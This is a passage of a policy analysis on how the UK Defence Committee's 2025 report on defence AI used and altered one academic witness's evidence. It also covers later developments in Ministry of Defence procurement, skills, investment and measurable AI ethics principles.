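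Two witnesses identified problems that a better demand signal would not solve. Van der Lem said his company often struggled to talk to the people who would use its software. Working through a prime could make this worse, because a soldier's complaint might have to pass through the MoD's procurement staff and the prime before it reached the programmer. Contact was much closer in Cartlidge's favourite success story. A small British company had sent drones to Ukraine, received feedback from the front and sent back improved versions within days.

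Richard Drake of Anduril, an American defence technology company, was more concerned about how the MoD paid. His company updated its software every two weeks, while larger suppliers tended to charge the Government for each update. He wanted something closer to a subscription. If the MoD announced exactly what it needed but kept its old contracts, companies like his would still struggle to supply it.

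### Skills and careers

On skills, Soare said that her own team had sometimes had to turn down the best candidate for a defence project because that person was Chinese (Q33). Stringer had heard of similar cases, including one in which a large IT company took months to find someone suitable for a sponsored PhD in a sensitive field. Soare wanted to make science and engineering more attractive to British students, and to recruit more people from partner countries in Europe, North America and the Indo-Pacific.

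Companies of all sizes had told her they would be short of skilled people if they had to increase production and that shortages sometimes made them miss MoD deadlines (Q34). Morphett said Lockheed Martin UK had trouble recruiting but had ample staff for the experiments the MoD was then running. The shortage would become serious if the MoD turned those experiments into large programmes, as Soare and the other witnesses were urging.

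She supported the idea, already circulating in defence, of employing AI specialists for four to six years and then letting them return to civilian work, instead of hoping to keep them for 20 or 30. The country would still have their skills, and the MoD would not have to offer a lifetime career to people who did not want one. Lincoln made much the same argument in March, saying that people the MoD trained and then lost would strengthen the wider AI sector. But Harwood warned that defence had tried several times to make it easier to move between government and industry and had "never really managed to pull it off". Copinger-Symes said the MoD was working on it, though not as quickly as he would like.

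Slow vetting would also make short spells less worthwhile. Van der Lem complained that security clearance took weeks or months but that companies new to defence needed it within hours. If a specialist on a four-year contract waited six months for clearance, the MoD would lose an eighth of the time it was paying for.

The MoD had also acted on pay, which Soare said little about. Richard Drax, a Conservative MP, noted in February that the ministry had recently advertised for a deputy head of the Defence AI Centre at about £60,000, which Payne considered uncompetitive. Lincoln said a new pay framework for digital staff, introduced the previous year, added up to £18,000 in some roles and broadly matched the median private-sector rate. That should help with ordinary recruitment, but the most sought-after AI engineers earn far more than the median. The reserves may be a more promising way to recruit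 them. Copinger-Symes said the forces already had part-time specialists in fields such as cyber-security, some of whom gave their time for free.

Finally, Soare said nobody outside the MoD knew how many people with AI skills it needed. Industry might ask universities for 25,000 people within a year, she said, but the MoD had not made clear whether 3% or 20% of the force should have AI skills. In a force of 150,000, that would mean 4,500 or 30,000 people. If they stayed for five years on average, the MoD would have to replace 900 or 6,000 a year. The higher figure would be unrealistic for expert programmers but modest for staff who only need to use AI tools competently, so a target would have to specify the level of skill as well as the number.

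The MoD had promised in the Strategy to work this out through a skills framework and benchmarks for recruitment and retention. On 19 March its witnesses told MPs about 20,000 apprentices, more than 100 sponsored PhDs and training agreements with Microsoft and Google, but they did not say how many AI specialists the department had or how many it wanted.

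## How the Committee's report used her evidence, and what followed

Emma Lewell-Buck, Jesse Norman and Derek Twigg had attended Soare's hearing, but the other eight members of the Defence Committee formed after the July 2024 election had to rely on the transcript, the written submissions and Kenneth Payne's advice. The Committee published its report on 10 January 2025, nearly eleven months after she gave evidence.

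### How the Committee reported her answers

The Defence Committee named Soare as the source of a fact or an argument in ten of its report's 123 numbered paragraphs. It used other answers of hers without naming her, giving only a question number in a footnote. In paragraph 52, for example, it wrote that companies considered the MoD "very difficult" to work with, a phrase from her answer to Q17. Paragraphs 87 and 88, on the shortage of skilled staff and the MoD's failure to say what skills it needs, rest entirely on her answer to Q34. The Committee similarly built its main criticism of the MoD around a "say-do gap" without crediting Stringer, who had borrowed the phrase from an American general.

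The MPs reported most of her points accurately, but in a few places they changed the meaning. Soare had said that "about one in five or six" start-ups lasted more than four years. In paragraph 12, the MPs changed this to fewer than one in five. The new wording fits most of her range, but it drops "about" and sets no lower limit, and the MPs presented it as a fact about the sector. The true survival rate is probably much higher, so they made a doubtful figure look more certain than she had.

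In paragraph 13, the Committee wrote that the UK was estimated to invest twice as much in defence AI as "France and Germany". Soare had said "French or German". If each country spent £500 million, her version would put British spending at £1 billion, but a reader could take the Committee's version to mean £2 billion. The Committee also left out the £1 billion estimate itself and the fact that her own team had produced it. For the size of the military AI sector, it used the £285 million figure from KBR and Frazer-Nash. If it had printed both figures, it would have had to explain what each one measured.

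The Committee changed Soare's evidence most in paragraph 14, where it reported her as saying that there was little data on the size and structure of the UK's defence AI sector. In the transcript published by the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee, she first said she believed the MoD and the rest of government did have data, but she was unsure where it was, who knew about it and whether anyone used it. She then cited the Government's defence and security industrial strategy as an example, saying it contained little about the sector's size, and the Committee kept only that part.

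A shortage of data and a failure to use it need different remedies. If an official has a spreadsheet of 200 start-ups that nobody opens, adding more companies through a new survey will not solve the problem. The Committee went on to recommend measures for comparing the UK's sector with those of other countries (paragraph 16). This answers Keith Dear, who had pointed out in written evidence that the MoD had no formal way of making such comparisons, but it would not get anyone to use the data already collected.

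Other changes are smaller:

- **The difficult customer.** Soare was passing on what small firms in the UK and Europe had told her about defence in general. The Committee applied it to the MoD alone. She did go on to talk about the MoD, so this is defensible, but it hides the possibility that other European ministries are just as hard to deal with.
- **Regret.** In paragraph 63 the MPs credited her with the idea that UK defence tries to avoid "regret" over failed purchases. Black had introduced the word, and she was responding to him. She had also called wasted time "much more important" than a purchase that went wrong, whereas the Committee wrote only that excessive caution costs capability too.
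- **Short careers.** In paragraph 92 the proposal to employ specialists for four to six years appears as her suggestion. She had presented it as something people in defence were already considering.

### Her points in the recommendations

Five of the Committee's recommendations are close to something Soare had said. Other witnesses had made similar points about four of them.

| Recommendation (paragraph) | Soare's nearest point | Others who raised it |
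|---|---|---|
| Set out an action plan for the Defence AI Strategy, with measures of success (29) | Outsiders could not see progress, and the Strategy had no clear metrics | Palantir, Dear, Black |
| Send small companies a clear demand signal and help them work with primes (66) | Tell companies what problems the MoD needs to solve, and make more use of partnerships | On demand: KBR and Frazer-Nash, BAE Systems, the trade body ADS. On partnerships: Thales, Faculty AI, Stringer |
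| Map the digital infrastructure and identify weaknesses (78) | Study supply chains for single points of failure | Black on foreign dependence; BAE Systems, Faculty AI and the trade body techUK on secure cloud computing |
| Map AI skills and shortages (100) | Nobody outside the MoD knew how many skilled people it needed | None cited |
| Make it easier to move between defence and civilian work (101) | Employ specialists for a few years at a time | Stringer, Morphett, Harwood |

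The skills mapping probably draws mostly on her evidence, since the Committee cited nobody else for the complaint behind it. But she had asked what share of the force should have AI skills, while the MPs asked which skills the whole defence AI sector lacked. The MoD could therefore answer the MPs by listing scarce specialisms, without ever giving the share she had asked about. According to the Committee, the MoD had already appointed a lead for AI talent and skills in June 2024, four months after the hearing, and was developing the skills framework it had promised in the Strategy.

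She probably had little influence on the careers recommendation. The Haythornthwaite Review, a study of armed forces careers published in June 2023, had already proposed letting people take temporary jobs outside the services, and the Committee drew on it directly.

The MPs quoted Soare's complaint that there was "not enough transparency" about the Strategy's implementation. They relied on written evidence from Palantir and Dear to show the lack of measures, although she had raised it in two answers. They also supported her complaint with points she had not made. Two and a half years after the Strategy appeared, the Committee could not tell which parts of the MoD had sent the formal responses due within six months. Only the Army had published its own AI strategy, and the Navy had kept its plan private.

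Oddly, the Committee did not ask the MoD to publish the implementation plan. It asked for an update on progress and a clear action plan. These would be useful, but without the implementation plan MPs could not tell which targets the MoD had missed or quietly dropped.

The recommendation on infrastructure is also narrower than what Soare wanted. The Committee's list covers computing power, secure cloud services, data centres, semiconductors, quantum computing and advanced AI models. It leaves out her main concerns, which were the minerals used in chips and the small suppliers several levels below a prime contractor. In an assessment limited to that list, a British data centre might look secure even if its servers depended on a single foreign refinery. However, the MPs said the list was not exhaustive, so the MoD was free to look further.

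### "AI-ready" and "AI-native"

In paragraph 37 the Committee argued against the MoD's aim of becoming AI-ready, because AI was changing so quickly that the MoD would never finish getting ready. It said the department should instead try to become "AI-native", which meant using AI instinctively as a core part of its work.

Soare had criticised the same aim in her answer to Q26, but for a different reason. She thought a force that became AI-ready only after ten years would have fallen far behind. The MoD could meet her objection by preparing sooner and then using AI, but an earlier date would not satisfy the Committee, because the meaning of "ready" would keep changing.

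The MPs did not cite Soare's remark, so their report did not repeat her mistake about a ten-year deadline. They did cite Black's reply to the same question when they discussed basic AI skills. They based their argument on Cartlidge's admission that the MoD had further to go, and on what Stringer and several companies had said about the speed of software development. There is no sign that the term "AI-native" came from Soare.

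The Committee had criticised the MoD for setting goals without measures, but its own new aim has the same weakness, which she might have noticed. The Strategy had given MoD organisations five tests of readiness, including whether they had usable data, enough computing power, and models they could update quickly. A naval headquarters, for example, could answer those questions each year, even if the standard kept rising. The Committee set no tests for being AI-native, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure whether an organisation uses AI "instinctively".

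The MoD's senior leaders came close to the Committee's idea in a letter to staff, *Putting artificial intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK defence*. They called AI essential to how the department deters, fights and wins, and told all staff that they would take part in the transformation. Soare had asked for this kind of direction from senior leaders, though she had also wanted benchmarks.

### What the Committee left out

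The Committee used few of Soare's numbers. It left out her comparison of private investment in America and Europe, her estimate of the return on digital research and her figures on Chinese suppliers. There are doubts about all three, so the report is better without them.

Three other omissions mattered more. Soare had said that much of the MoD's digital budget went on maintaining and upgrading existing systems. The Committee did not mention this, but it recommended a fund for turning successful prototypes into equipment in regular use, with the money to come from the existing procurement budget (paragraph 70). If the MoD had £100 million for software and spent £70 million on upkeep, the new fund would have to compete for the remaining £30 million unless the MoD retired some of its older systems. Black had told the hearing that governments were reluctant to retire such systems because they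 had already spent so much on them.

The Committee also ignored her point that most AI companies were in the south and south-east. It proposed that the Defence AI Centre should have its own premises, where the armed forces, companies and researchers could meet (paragraph 47), but did not specify a location. A building in London would be convenient for most existing companies, while one in Newcastle or Manchester might help to create the northern industry that Soare wanted the MoD to support.

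The Committee also left out Soare's evidence on accelerators. It wanted the MoD to show small companies how to sell to the ministry, and she had said that many were already entering the defence market through programmes run by primes and private investors. The MoD could have used that information to decide whether to improve its own route or work with the existing ones.

### The Commons statement and the Government's reply

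Lewell-Buck presented the report to the House of Commons on 13 January 2025. Hansard shows that she thanked Payne and Cartlidge by name but did not mention Soare or any other outside witness. Some of Soare's concerns still came up. Lewell-Buck said the MoD had to become a better customer if it wanted to work with small, innovative companies.

Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, asked whether the MoD had specialists who could properly assess proposals for new weapons. Lewell-Buck could not give him a firm answer. She said the Sub-Committee had not received all the information it wanted, and the MPs still had no clear picture of what the MoD was doing with AI. Soare, an academic working from published documents, had made the same complaint. The Sub-Committee was not much better informed, even though it had questioned the minister and two of the department's most senior figures.

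Cartlidge, by then in opposition, asked the Committee to look at how the MoD shared secret information with small companies as well as primes. He also suggested case studies of civilian companies that had successfully entered defence. The Committee could have used these to test Soare's account of start-ups that ran out of money while they waited, especially if it had compared the successful companies with ones that gave up.

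The Government replied twelve weeks after the report came out, and the Defence Committee published the reply on 4 April 2025 as *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). In its announcement, which appeared in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2025), the Committee restated its view that AI was already giving armed forces an advantage in Ukraine, but did not list the recommendations the Government had accepted.

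The Committee had wanted the Strategy's action plan in the Government's response to the Strategic Defence Review rather than in that reply. The Prime Minister had launched the review, a wider study of the armed forces, in July 2024. Its terms of reference covered the use of digital technology but did not specifically mention AI. AI had become more prominent by the time the review was finished in 2025. The Ministry of Defence has since said that, according to the review, innovations in AI and digital warfare will be key to stronger armed forces. The Committee had never doubted that the MoD thought AI important, but it wanted to know what the department planned to do and how anyone could tell whether the plan had worked.

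### Spending, procurement and small firms since the report

In a written answer to a peer on 8 April 2025, the Ministry of Defence (2025) said it had more than 400 AI-related projects and programmes. Soare had wanted leaders to ask their commands how many real AI projects they were running. The figure partly answers that question, but it does not show how many of the projects had produced something the armed forces were using.

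If her spending estimate of almost £1 billion covered about 400 projects, the average would be about £2.5 million per project. A few large programmes could easily account for most of the money, and hundreds of small trials for very little.

The MoD had begun to change its procurement process before the Committee reported. On 28 February 2024, eight days after Soare's hearing, it published an Integrated Procurement Model, under which it would put a basic working version of new equipment into service quickly and improve it in stages, instead of waiting for a complete design. Soare and the other witnesses had asked for something similar, but too late to have prompted it. The MoD planned to have the model in place by the end of 2025, but the Committee noted that the new Government had not confirmed whether it would keep it. In December 2024, however, ministers published a statement of intent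 for a new Defence Industrial Strategy, which promised to increase the pace of procurement dramatically and to work more with small technology companies.

Complaints about slow progress continued. In June 2026 the Chief of the Defence Staff, the UK's most senior military officer, warned that the country risked losing conflicts unless it adopted AI much faster (Koopman, *UK defence chief*, 2026). The Committee had wanted whoever held that post to lead the change. In the same week, Saran's *AI Summit London* (2026) contrasted the speed of AI development with the slow pace of innovation in the armed forces.

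The late Defence Investment Plan gave small companies a more specific reason to worry. The plan is meant to show what the MoD will spend its money on. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *MoD follow-up Spring 2026* (2026), the delay was undermining modernisation and damaging the defence industry, particularly small firms. A published plan would have been a much stronger demand signal than a general promise to buy more AI.

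Towards the end of 2026 the Government was putting money into individual companies. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) announced on 23 November that two public funds had invested in Agon, a British developer of autonomous defence systems. On 2 December, in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, named the first two winners of a scheme to support British AI companies. The MoD and the Treasury joined the announcement.

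Public investment may help with the shortage of capital that Firlej had described to the inquiry. It can also encourage private investors, who may take it as a sign that the Government is serious about a company. But companies like these need long-term supply contracts from the armed forces as well as money to develop products, and the Committee had found that the MoD was good at supporting prototypes but poor at bringing them into regular use.

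### Measuring ethical principles

After the report appeared, Soare commented on ethics, a subject the inquiry had set aside. In Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield*, she said the Defence AI Strategy was very clear that the UK would take a principled and "human-centric" approach, but she wanted the MoD to strengthen parts of it so that its ethical principles were "quantifiable and measurable". She had made the same criticism of the Strategy's practical goals in 2022 and 2024.

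For example, the MoD might promise that software for identifying targets will be reliable. To make that promise measurable, it would have to record how often the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, test the software in fog and darkness as well as good weather, and decide in advance what error rate would stop the armed forces from using it. Some principles are harder to turn into numbers. An officer may approve every strike but have only a few seconds to consider each one, so a count of human approvals would be weak evidence that anyone was really in control.

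The MoD already had some of the rules and posts needed for this. In November 2024 it published rules on the safe and responsible use of AI, and each of its main organisations then nominated a senior officer to be responsible for it. These officers must show that their systems address fairness, accountability, robustness and human oversight, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. They must also ensure staff know where to take concerns. This gives MPs someone to hold responsible, which the Strategy had not done. The arrangement would meet Soare's request if the officers had to produce test results as well as written assurances.

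By October 2026 other writers were also focusing on safeguards. Cole and Wilkinson called for them in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), as a new government renewed its commitment to AI. In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), Overton, of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticised the secrecy surrounding military AI, the MoD's reliance on private contractors and the weakness of existing protections. Making AI principles measurable would not by itself answer the complaint about secrecy. If only the MoD and its contractor could see a targeting system's error rate, Parliament would still have to take the department's word that the system met the principle.
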